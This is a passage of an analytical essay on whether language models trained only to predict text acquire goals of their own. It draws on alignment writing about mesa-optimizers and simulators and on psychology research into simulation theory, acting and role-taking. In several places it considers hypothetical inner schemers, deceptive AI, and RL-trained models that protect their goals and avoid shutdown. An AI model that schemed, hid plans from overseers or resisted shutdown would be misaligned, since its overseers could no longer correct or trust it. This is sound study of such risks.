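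These results show that a trained network can outperform the people who produced its training data, but the models did not learn by prediction alone. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof whether or not any mathematician would have written it, so it can favour methods that log loss would penalize as unlikely. Researchers often add it for this reason when they want a model to surpass the people it learns from. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, starts from demonstrations by imperfect experts and uses reinforcement learning to improve on them.

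Selecting among attempts can also make a predictor look more capable than it is in a single attempt. If one in a thousand of its proofs is correct and a program can check them, 5,000 independent attempts will include a correct one more than 99 percent of the time. The predictor and the checker together form an optimizer, but the checker supplies the criterion for selecting proofs. A clearer test would be whether a model trained only on text from before a discovery could make that discovery without further training or selection among its answers. Even then, the model could succeed by combining facts that different authors had published, so researchers would also have to examine how it reached the discovery.

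## Whether representing a goal amounts to having it

According to step 5 of the argument, a network that plans has goals of its own or easily acquires them. Yudkowsky expects strong predictors to end up with goals, but he also gives an example of why predicting a person doesn't make a network like that person. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he imagines someone who can predict a person's mistakes becoming an actress and playing that person. She makes the same mistakes on stage, but that doesn't make her as error-prone as her character.

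### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the example in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of the supplement to their 2025 book. Their actress learns to predict every drunk in one bar as an individual. This doesn't make her drunk. If it did, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. Anyone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore learn not to make her drunk. Similarly, a network that predicts reports of drug experiences would do worse if its own processing became disordered.

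This is convincing for drunkenness, which impairs nearly everything a person does, but a goal need not impair anything. The actress could share a regular's wish to keep the bar open and still predict him well. She also has goals of her own before she enters the bar, such as getting paid. The analogy assumes that a network has something comparable, which is what step 5 has to establish. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe what lies behind a model's human-looking "mask" as unknown and not very human-like.

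*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains another objection. The optimist argues that if predicting drunks doesn't make you drunk, then by the same reasoning a network should be able to predict the answers to modular arithmetic (arithmetic as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) without doing the arithmetic. But researchers have looked inside small networks trained on such sums and found that they do carry out the arithmetic, by placing the numbers on a circle and using trigonometry to add them. The pessimist replies that the sums are the whole task, whereas an actress predicting drunks needs knowledge about drunks on top of everything else she knows.

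Both points may hold for planning. A network might have to run a character's planning to predict him, just as it has to do the sums, without his goal guiding anything else the network does.

### What the plan decides

Suppose a model is predicting the last chapter of a novel. Crane, the steward of a rich widow, wants to inherit her house, and he has hidden a letter from her niece. The widow asks whether her niece has written. The model contains a planner, which estimates Crane's chance of inheriting after each possible reply. With invented numbers:

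| Crane's reply | Chance that he inherits after it | Model's probability for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "No, madam." | 60% | 55% |
| "Only to ask for money." | 70% | 15% |
| "Yes, here is her letter." | 10% | 5% |
| "Not since she fell ill." | 5% | 25% |

The last reply is a slip, because only the hidden letter mentions the illness. If Crane were a real person with this planner in his head, the planner's result would decide what he said, and he would tell the lie about money. The model instead uses that result as evidence about what the novelist will write. It assigns the slip a probability of 25 percent because schemers in novels often give themselves away at the end, even though the slip is the worst reply for Crane's plan.

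A model that wanted Crane to inherit might shift probability away from the slip. If the last column of the table matches the true frequencies, the average loss on this reply is 1.60 bits. Lowering the probability of the slip to 1 percent and moving the other 24 points to the lie about money would raise the average loss to 2.56 bits. Training therefore works against any goal that distorts the predictions but doesn't affect one that leaves them unchanged.

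Although Leela's policy network is trained to imitate a search for winning moves, in some puzzles it computes the right move internally and then outputs a different one. So finding a planner's result inside a network doesn't establish that the result controls the output.

*Janus Simulators*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of choosing an action for its consequences. A person who had to predict the text of a manuscript as accurately as possible might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask what is in it. GPT could probably explain how to make that call, and the answer would improve its prediction, but it doesn't consider making the call as an option for itself.

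### Whether the goal outlasts the scene

In the next scene, the niece sets out to expose Crane. To predict her well, a model has to plan on her behalf and against Crane. If the goal is exchangeable, the model could do this by giving the same planner a different goal. If it kept Crane's goal, it would write a niece who was strangely easy to fool. A goal that changes whenever the speaker does is unlikely to be the network's own.

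Some cases fall between representing a goal and having it. In an online discussion of whether very capable models must have goals, one participant distinguished a system that works towards a fixed goal in every context from one that can work towards different goals in different contexts, and thought high capability implies only the second kind. Another participant replied that the second kind is unstable. For example, someone who drops everything at the sight of ice cream is worse at whatever else they are doing, and will try to correct this if they notice. Similarly, someone who refuses free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed about it on Wednesday. This participant also argued that competent research requires at least some long-term goals, which create pressure to make the other goals consistent with them.

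Pressure towards consistent goals is plausible for a system with long projects to finish. But a predictor of novels gets lower loss by switching from Crane's goal to the niece's, so any such pressure on it would have to come from another kind of training or use.

### Whether the network would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is, roughly, an agent if it would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. This test doesn't require finding a goal inside the system. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, since it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

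Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, 0.30. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will choose left. It will also switch if the ice changes so that it usually slips the wrong way. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues use such differences to separate what an agent values for its own sake, here the cheese, from what matters to it only as a means.

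Crane passes this test within the novel. If a letter from the niece would now make the widow disinherit her, he would hand it over, and a model that plans for him would make that reply more likely. Crane values the widow's distrust only as a means of getting the house, so he would have no reason to hide letters if a court had already awarded it to him.

To pass, the network would have to respond to the effects of its own outputs. Suppose a program pays a real steward £1,000 whenever the model gives "No, madam" a probability above 60 percent. A trained network with fixed weights will give the same probabilities as before, since its input hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues judge a thermostat similarly. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat together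 with its creation process as an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

By the same reasoning, the network and its prediction training would together count as an agent, because a different scoring rule would have produced a different network. That agent's objective would be a low loss and would not include Crane's inheritance.

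A language model is a harder case than a thermostat because a user can describe the payment in the prompt. The model's probabilities might then change because people write differently when money is involved. It would be better evidence of a goal if the model kept favouring the output that triggers the payment when experimenters changed which output that was. But the model could also do this because it is predicting a greedy character described in the prompt, so the pattern would have to hold across many unrelated texts before it suggested that the network had a goal of its own.

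### Reusing the planner

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. In the novel, the planner that works for Crane would work equally well for another goal, but something has to run it for that goal. A reader of the paper pointed out that the network would then contain an optimizer rather than be one, because it would be a policy that decides when to use the planner for prediction and when to use it for its own ends. The reply was that training produces the policy as well as the planner, so a network could learn either use.

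A model that uses a planner to predict an agent could also use it to pursue a goal of its own, but log loss rewards only the use for prediction. Running the planner again for the model's own goal takes computation that could have improved the prediction. The possibility of reuse is therefore a better reason to think that later training could easily add a goal than to think that learning to predict is enough to produce one.

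The pessimist in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* also denies that a represented goal would take over. An AI may have to model a nice person to predict what that person would say, but he sees no reason for this model to end up in control of the whole AI. He says that would be like your beliefs about what your boss wants taking control of your brain. The optimist answers that this argument assumes an agent that has a model of people, and that a language model isn't that kind of agent.

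If the optimist is right, there is nobody behind the characters to misuse the planner or to restrain them, so Crane's aims would shape whatever the model writes for him as long as the story continues. The pessimist accepts the optimist's description of the model "for now", but expects powerful systems to use general searches that can be pointed at different goals, and so to need something like a "goal slot". As with reuse, this leaves open whether prediction training would ever put a permanent goal in the slot.

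### Planning the prediction itself

Another argument is that a goal could arise from the work of predicting. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that a predictor needs parts that steer its attention. A more detailed version, from an online debate about predictive models, divides the work into simulating a situation, finding the part of the simulation that matters for the next token, and putting that part into words. As the simulations become more complex, the last two steps may require a powerful general search. That search could have a slightly wrong goal, such as convincing people of the result instead of putting it into words, and a powerful search for ways to convince people would be dangerous.

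When predicting the novel, the network might have to divide its limited depth between Crane's plan and the novelist's habits. The criterion for dividing it would be accurate prediction, which would stay the same when the story moved from Crane to the niece. Accurate prediction is therefore a better candidate for the network's own goal than Crane's inheritance is. But this criterion governs only how the network uses its own layers. Prediction training would not favor a criterion of convincing people, because no one reads the predictions.

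Critics in that debate doubted that the search exists. Researchers can often turn a middle layer's activations into a rough prediction with one simple operation, which suggests that a network doesn't first complete a simulation and then search for a way to express it. The proponent replied that every layer might do a little of both. Another critic guessed that language models are internally more like a huge look-up table of mostly shallow patterns about text. The proponent agreed that current models probably work this way, but doubted that such an architecture could reach general intelligence.

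One participant was over 90 percent confident that training tends to produce some weakly defined form of inner optimization, and 75 percent confident that it doesn't tend to produce agentic optimizers in GPT-like models without fine-tuning. These are personal guesses, but they are consistent, because allocating computation is a kind of optimization that doesn't require a goal in the outside world.

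### Two senses of modelling a person

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgment, "complete with internal motives". A forum commenter complained that the paper mixes two senses of "human modelling". In the first, the network runs a model of Crane and consults it as a source of information. In the second, the network's own algorithm becomes a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that is a good way to approximate what such a reasoner would say. Only in the second case would the reasoner's goals belong to the whole network.

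A later comment in the same discussion accepted that such a change probably wouldn't happen under most training objectives. It suggested that the change was more plausible for distinctly human tasks, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction, but called the argument "pretty speculative".

Imagine a network trained only to predict the prison sentences given by one judge, who wants to deter burglars. The arithmetic example suggests that it might learn a procedure much like hers, and nothing in its task requires it to treat the goal as hers rather than its own. If a court used its predictions as actual sentences, her goal would shape the outcome of case after case, and it would be hard to insist that the network merely represented the goal. The network would still differ from the judge in one way, because she might change her policy if she learned that long sentences increase burglary,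 while it would go on predicting the old sentences.

A model trained on thousands of novels can't take on everyone's motives at once, since Crane, the niece and the novelist want different things. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one person. It adds that people predict someone's anger partly by letting themselves feel angry, but this works because human brains are alike, and a network doesn't start out similar to the people it predicts.

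### Planning that serves only prediction

Some researchers accept that language models plan ahead but deny that this is evidence of goals. In one exchange about whether pre-training produces a mesa-optimizer, a participant argued that the planning found so far could be "purely epistemic", meaning that it only helps the network predict the text. This participant suggested calling such a network an example of "mesa-induction". The other side accepted the term, considered induction a restricted type of optimization, and said it had never meant to imply agency. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what "optimizer" means.

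The remaining substantive issue was whether reasoning well involves agency. The participant who proposed the term conceded that it does in principle, especially when time is short, because a reasoner has to choose what to think about. Making that choice is again planning one's own computation, and a reasoner can do it solely to be accurate.

The table of Crane's replies shows planning of this epistemic kind. Planning is harder to classify when the model writes the novel itself. If the model predicts that Crane will be caught, it may have him drop a glove in the library three pages before his capture. The glove makes the capture more likely, so the prediction helps to make itself true, as with the rabbit in the couplet. From outside, this looks just like a novelist working towards an ending.

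The two explanations make different predictions about unusual clues. Suppose the surest way to have Crane caught is for him to hand the widow a signed confession for no reason. A system that aimed only at his capture would write that. A predictor would give it a very low probability, because hardly any novelist would write it. It would choose the glove, because novels with such endings often contain one. But a system that aimed at a believable capture would also choose the glove, so a test with only believable clues couldn't distinguish it from a predictor.

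### One token at a time

A related objection to step 5 is that training scores each forward pass on the token it predicts. One defender of this view argued that any optimizer inside the network would need a goal that, in practice, leads to good predictions of that one token, and that such a goal could hardly amount to wanting long-range effects in the world. If a separate goal made the output deviate, training would have removed it. The defender compared believing in a hidden agent behind the characters to believing that a data centre must have its own aims because its chips could run other programs, but conceded that hidden agents are somewhat more plausible in a language model because its internal processing is more complicated.

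Others add that a schemer inside the network would exist only during a single forward pass, so it would lose its plans unless it left messages for itself in the output, which would still have to predict well. This overstates the difficulty, because later passes can read activations from earlier tokens, and training could have stored a plan in the weights.

Training also favours activations that help a network predict tokens beyond the next one. Some critics therefore say that prediction differs from long-term agency only in how far ahead the reward extends. But the two also differ in whether the network can affect what it is scored on. When a network trains on a novel, the whole text is already written, and its predictions don't change what comes later. Preparing early to predict a glove on page 300 can improve its score, but trying to steer the plot can't, even if the score covers the whole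 book.

### When outputs shape later inputs

In the sampling loop, the model's outputs do have consequences, because whatever it writes for Crane becomes part of the text it continues. But sampling doesn't change the weights, so the network doesn't learn to exploit those consequences without further training on its own outputs. One researcher found the single-pass objection persuasive for models trained only on prediction, but much less persuasive for models given extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks. Models that protect their goals and avoid being shut down would do better in such training.

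Kulveit describes a slower loop that needs no reinforcement learning. People publish text written by language models, and later models train on it. Suppose a model finds an especially clear way to explain a formula, and students repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, that computation predicts more of the new training text, and training strengthens it. Over several generations, this would select computations that have shifted the world's text toward what they predict. Kulveit stresses that this can happen without the model wanting anything. But the loop means we can no longer assume that the model's predictions don't affect what it will later have to predict.

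A system can also act to influence the world when none of its parts has that aim. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. The objective of the "critic" is to forecast the reward for each possible action accurately, and the objective of the "actor" is to choose actions the critic rates highly. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the whole system isn't trying to influence the reward. A company could create an agent in the same way by letting a program act on a language model's forecasts, even if the model itself had no goals.

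### Where the disputants stand

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a predictor takes on the goals of the people it predicts. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, he and Soares write that a simulation "doesn't usually leak out" and turn the predictor into what it predicts. They think this is true even of admirable goals. An AI trained on all the kind things people have said might move its readers to tears, but they think its kindness would be a performance. They do expect prediction to lead to steering eventually, but toward aims that don't come from the people it predicts. So for Yudkowsky, step 5 doesn't depend on the predictor adopting the goals it represents.

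janus also separates the network from its characters in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, but calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", that is, if it has learned what prediction training aims at and nothing else. Kulveit's 2023 account of the feedback loop is less reassuring about the future. He thinks that pure predictors are a somewhat unstable kind of system, which will tend to turn into systems that also act on the world once the loop between their outputs and their inputs closes.

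Steven Byrnes, a researcher who compares AI with the brain, argues that people imitate others because past rewards have led them to want to. A language model trained on prediction, he says, imitates human text without wanting to. If he is right, even imitation isn't one of the network's goals.

Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that these systems make predictions but don't want to, so he doesn't expect them to look for ways to make the world easier to predict. Similarly, people see well without making good vision a long-term priority. Pope and Nora Belrose have also criticized the idea that a goal is a separate component that drives the rest of a network, and prefer to treat goals as patterns in behaviour. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a goal the network represents has become its own, and one can only ask how the network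 behaves across many texts.

Alex Turner, another critic of the standard arguments about inner goals, still accepts that training an AI aggressively on the outcomes of tasks may well produce persistent inner reasoning about consequences. He objects most to an argument that would apply equally to such training and to pre-training on text. Hubinger agreed with him on this, and said that arguments from simplicity for expecting deceptive AI also work differently for models trained purely on prediction.

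## What people do when they simulate other minds or play a role

Yudkowsky and Soares's actress in the bar is imaginary, but psychologists have studied real actors, readers of fiction, and people who predict what others will think or do. People are a useful test case because they predict other planners every day, using brains that also make their own plans. If working out someone's plans tended to make a predictor pursue them, this should sometimes happen to people.

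### Using one's own mind as the model

According to simulation theory, people predict others by using their own minds to process the other person's beliefs and desires. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman gave the most comprehensive account in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Frank, who is standing outside a café and wants a beer. His decision-making turns his belief and desire into a decision to go in, and he does. An observer who is elsewhere and isn't thirsty can imagine having the same belief and desire and feed them into her own decision-making, which produces an imagined decision to go in. She stays where she is because she is running the process "off-line", disconnected from action.

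In Goldman's account, the observer then looks inward, recognizes what kind of mental state she has produced, and attributes it to Frank. Gordon thinks she can usually skip those steps. She imagines being Frank, and whatever "I" decide in that imagined situation already represents his decision.

The main rival to simulation theory is theory-theory, which holds that people apply general rules about minds, mostly without being aware of it. One such rule is that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. Some theorists think children work out the rules from evidence, as scientists do, and others think the core rules are innate. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two theories to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave, which are calculating the answer from aerodynamics and testing a model. Simulation theory is like testing a model,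 except that people don't have to build one because they can use their own minds.

Both theories can yield the same prediction about Frank, but only simulation uses the observer's own planner to make it. Baker and colleagues' inverse planning is compatible with either. Gordon (2025) points out in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* that Baker and colleagues describe an observer who inverts a theory of how people plan, but acknowledge that she could invert her own planning process instead. Gordon favours the second option because a brain that already contains a planner would waste resources by storing a theory of planners as well. He also cites experiments in which watching another person's movement interferes with one's own, and more so when the other person is reaching for a visible goal. This suggests that acting and observing share some machinery for controlling movement, but it provides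 little evidence about how people predict choices such as whether to change jobs.

Research on illness provides some evidence that people use some of the same processes to feel an emotion and to recognize it in others. People with Huntington's disease often have difficulty feeling disgust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes research in which they also struggled to recognize it in faces, though they could still infer it from other visual cues. So people seem to have a second way of recognizing even disgust that doesn't depend on feeling it.

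### The argument from error

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues that people's mistakes in predicting each other show that they rely on a theory. She compares two ways of predicting where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral water slide. Someone who tests this with a scale model will make small errors in all directions, while someone who wrongly believes, as many people do, that the tube will keep curving will err in only one direction. If people predicted each other by running an accurate model, namely their own minds, they shouldn't keep making the same kind of mistake.

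One of Saxe's examples is an experiment by Ted Ruffman with four-year-olds. A child and an adult saw two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with yellow beads. The experimenter hid a bead from the first dish in a bag, and the child knew that it was green but the adult didn't. Most children said "red" when asked what colour the adult thought the bead was. A child who simulated the adult correctly would have said that the adult didn't know, and one who failed to set aside her own knowledge would have said "green". Saxe attributes the answer "red" to a false rule in the children's theory of mind, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

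Adults make systematic errors too. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, husbands and wives rated their own responsibility for good and bad events in their marriage and predicted each other's ratings. They tended to claim about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad.

People can also be too optimistic about others. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment on obedience, an experimenter told participants to give a student increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the strongest shock. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 psychology students at Yale, and each predicted that no more than three people in a hundred would go that far.

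In *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, Short and Riggs (2016) reply that the students may well have simulated the participants, but without the pressure that made the participants obey. A student thinking calmly about the situation has no stern experimenter standing over her, so her simulation leaves out the bias towards obedience. Even students who watched the experiment unseen, knowing that the shocks were fake, expressed disbelief at what they saw. Short and Riggs explain the children's answers differently, by combining simulation with a limited capacity to process information.

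This explains the Milgram predictions well because leaving out a bias makes other people look more reasonable than they are, which is the direction in which the predictions were wrong. For the same reason, it doesn't by itself explain why the married couples saw a bias that wasn't there. Saxe also observes that two-year-olds can reason about desires that differ from their own but need at least another year to do the same for beliefs. This is also hard to explain by simulation alone, since children have had both desires and beliefs all their lives.

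Many researchers now think people predict others partly by simulating them and partly by using a theory of how minds work. Heal, for instance, restricts simulation to rational steps from one thought to another. Someone who knows that her friend wants sushi and that he has a sushi restaurant's number can work out what he will do by imagining herself in his place. But if he has taken a drug, she can't work out what he will feel by pretending to have taken it, and she needs to know what the drug does.

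Prediction training would correct an error like the Yale students' if the data included enough cases. Even the student who guessed 3 percent would have had an average log loss of 3.3 bits per participant, compared with 0.93 for a predictor that gave the true figure of 65 percent. A network can learn how often people obey without relying on what it "would do" in the experiment, whether or not it represents the pressure on them.

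### Keeping two minds apart

An observer who simulates someone has to keep her own beliefs and wishes out of the simulation, and keep the simulated ones out of her own decisions. Simulation theorists call this quarantine. Because it takes effort, they expect it to fail sometimes. The most common failure is egocentric bias, in which observers attribute too much of themselves to others. One form is the curse of knowledge, where people assume that others know what they themselves know. Saxe accepts that simulation theory easily explains the curse of knowledge as a simulation that starts from the wrong inputs.

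The standard false-belief test for children uses two dolls. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Four-year-olds generally give the right answer, the basket, but three-year-olds don't. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an actor who hadn't seen a toy move reached for its new location. Goldman and a colleague suggest that the infants merely imagine the world as the actor would see it. To answer a question about Sally, children must also judge what Sally believes and hold back their own knowledge. Researchers still disagree about whether the infants represent beliefs.

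Adults showed a similar pattern in a 1977 study by Lee Ross and colleagues, which Short and Riggs cite in support of simulation. The researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "REPENT", and then how many of their fellow students would agree to do it. Those who agreed thought 60 percent of the others would too, while those who refused thought 27 percent would.

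Not all of this gap has to be a mistake, because one's own choice is some evidence of what other people would choose. Imagine a student who knows nothing about her fellow students and considers every percentage equally likely. After one observation, her own choice, her estimate should be

(1 + 1)/(1 + 2) ≈ 67 percent

if she agrees and 33 percent if she refuses. The difference between these is about as large as the one Ross and colleagues found. Real students know a good deal about each other, so they should probably give less weight to their own choice, but the two averages alone don't show how much of the gap comes from failed quarantine.

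Gordon doubts that people start with two separate sets of beliefs. He thinks the brain initially treats a fact, such as a puddle in the path, as available to everyone. It marks the fact as known only to some people when a prediction fails or there is another reason to do so. On this view, egocentric errors happen when the brain hasn't made that correction.

*Under Influence* (2016) argues that if people simulate others, they should also sometimes make the reverse mistake and take the other person's beliefs for their own. This is closer to what step 5 of the argument requires. There is some evidence of this confusion, though it concerns self-descriptions and memories, which are a long way from new goals. *Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control?* cites work by Meyer and colleagues in which, after people took another person's perspective, their descriptions of their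 own traits and their memories became more like that person's.

### Actors in a scanner

Acting goes further than prediction, because an actor has to speak and move as the character. In *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet* (Brown, Cockett and Yuan, 2019), 15 trained actors silently answered questions such as "Would you tell your parents if you fell in love?" while a scanner measured their brain activity. They answered nine questions as themselves, nine on behalf of a close friend, nine as themselves but in a British accent, and nine as Romeo or Juliet at the time of the balcony scene.

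When the actors answered in character, regions along the middle of the frontal lobe were less active than when they answered as themselves. These regions are involved in thinking about oneself, so Brown and colleagues suggest that acting may involve a "loss of self". But answering in a British accent produced a similar but weaker reduction, even though the researchers had told the actors to keep their own identity and give their own answers. Reduced activity in these regions is therefore not a reliable sign that someone has taken on another person's aims. The precuneus, another region, was more active when the actors played Romeo or Juliet than in the other conditions.

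On average, the actors rated how far they had felt in character at 7.5 out of 10. But they also lay almost perfectly still because the scanner required it, though Juliet would have had no reason to. They were evidently still acting on their own aim of being good participants while they worked out what Juliet would say. The study measured brain activity only during the task, so it can't show whether the actors stayed partly in character afterwards.

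### Readers and people who defend the wrong opinion

Kaufman and Libby (2012), in *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking*, looked for effects after the role was over. By experience-taking they mean that a reader loses herself in a character and lives through the story as that person. In one of their six studies, 82 students who could vote in an upcoming election read about a student who overcomes car trouble, rain and long queues to cast his vote. The story was in the first or the third person, and the character attended either the readers' own university or another one. A week later, the readers reported whether they had voted. The percentages in the paper fit the following numbers:

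| Version of the story | Readers who said they had voted |
|---|---|
| First person, same university | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| First person, other university | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Third person, same university | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Third person, other university | 9 of 21 (43%) |

Readers of the first version also reported the most experience-taking, as Kaufman and Libby had predicted. But the evidence is fragile, because the difference between the four groups was barely significant statistically (p = 0.04) and would not have been if one person in the first group had answered differently. The study also relied on people's own reports of whether they had voted.

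Even if the effect is real, the story may not have given anyone a new goal. Before the election, readers in all groups rated their intention to vote highly. The average was nearly 8 out of 9 for the first version and 7.4 for the others, which was not a significant difference. The story may have helped some of them do what they already meant to do. In other studies in the same paper, readers described themselves as more like an introverted character, or expressed more favourable attitudes towards gay people after reading about a gay character. They answered in the same session as they read the story, so these studies don't show that the changes lasted.

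Defending an opinion can also shift what people believe. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) studied people who defended opinions they had never expressed. According to PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time*, 140 people answered questions about political issues and then received false feedback about their answers. The researchers expected views to change more in people who made up reasons for the false answers. They tested everyone again during the session and a week later, and report that the changes can last, even though political attitudes are usually quite stable. But the participants believed that the opinions were their own. Actors, and debaters who are assigned a side, know that the opinions aren't theirs, so their views may be less likely to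 change.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is the best-known supposed example of people being changed by a role they play, but it is now heavily contested and is poor evidence that a role by itself changes what people want. Students assigned to be guards mistreated students assigned to be prisoners. However, the experimenters told the guards what kind of atmosphere to create and pressed at least one of them to be tougher, so the guards may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. There was no comparison group without such instructions.

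There is therefore more support for short-lived carry-over, such as a changed self-description an hour after reading a story, than for lasting change. To show that someone had acquired a character's goal, researchers would need to find her still pursuing it much later, in situations unlike the story and even when it set back her earlier goals, but none of these studies tested for that.

### How far the comparison with trained predictors goes

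Dennett objected to simulation theory on the grounds that simulation needs a theory too. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about bridges, and he thought that imagining another person's beliefs was no different. Heal and Goldman replied that this is true only when the simulator differs from its target, and that one human mind can stand in for another because they work alike. A network lacks this similarity to people at the beginning of training, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in their example of anger, so it needs knowledge about people just as Dennett needs knowledge about bridges. Training might still produce a process in the network that works much like a person's planning, but the network would have to learn that process from text.

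Gordon's argument from economy applies to a brain that already plans for itself and can reuse its planner to predict others. A network trained only to predict has no such planner. If it learns to plan, it does so because planning improves its predictions, and any use of planning for goals of its own would come later, which is the order Hubinger and colleagues imagine. Evidence that people use their own planners to simulate others is therefore not evidence that predictors have goals.

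Something like a failure of quarantine occurs in language models. Mistral's frequent mistakes about what Noor the barista believed, for example, look like the curse of knowledge. The models in ANIMASK, which were more cautious than their characters would have been, also resemble people who attribute too much of themselves to others. But in these cases, a fact from the story or a habit from training affects the prediction. When a person confuses herself with someone else, her wishes can also affect her prediction, and it isn't clear that a pure predictor has any wishes.

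Playing a part can change a person lastingly because her brain keeps learning while she plays it. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it writes, so writing a villain in one story doesn't affect the next conversation unless developers train the model on what it wrote.

Finally, the actors in the scanner had their own aims, which kept Juliet from taking over. A pure predictor may have no aims that a character could displace or that could hold the character in check. The research on quarantine would be a closer comparison if later training gave a model lasting aims and the model used the same planner to pursue them and to predict other people.
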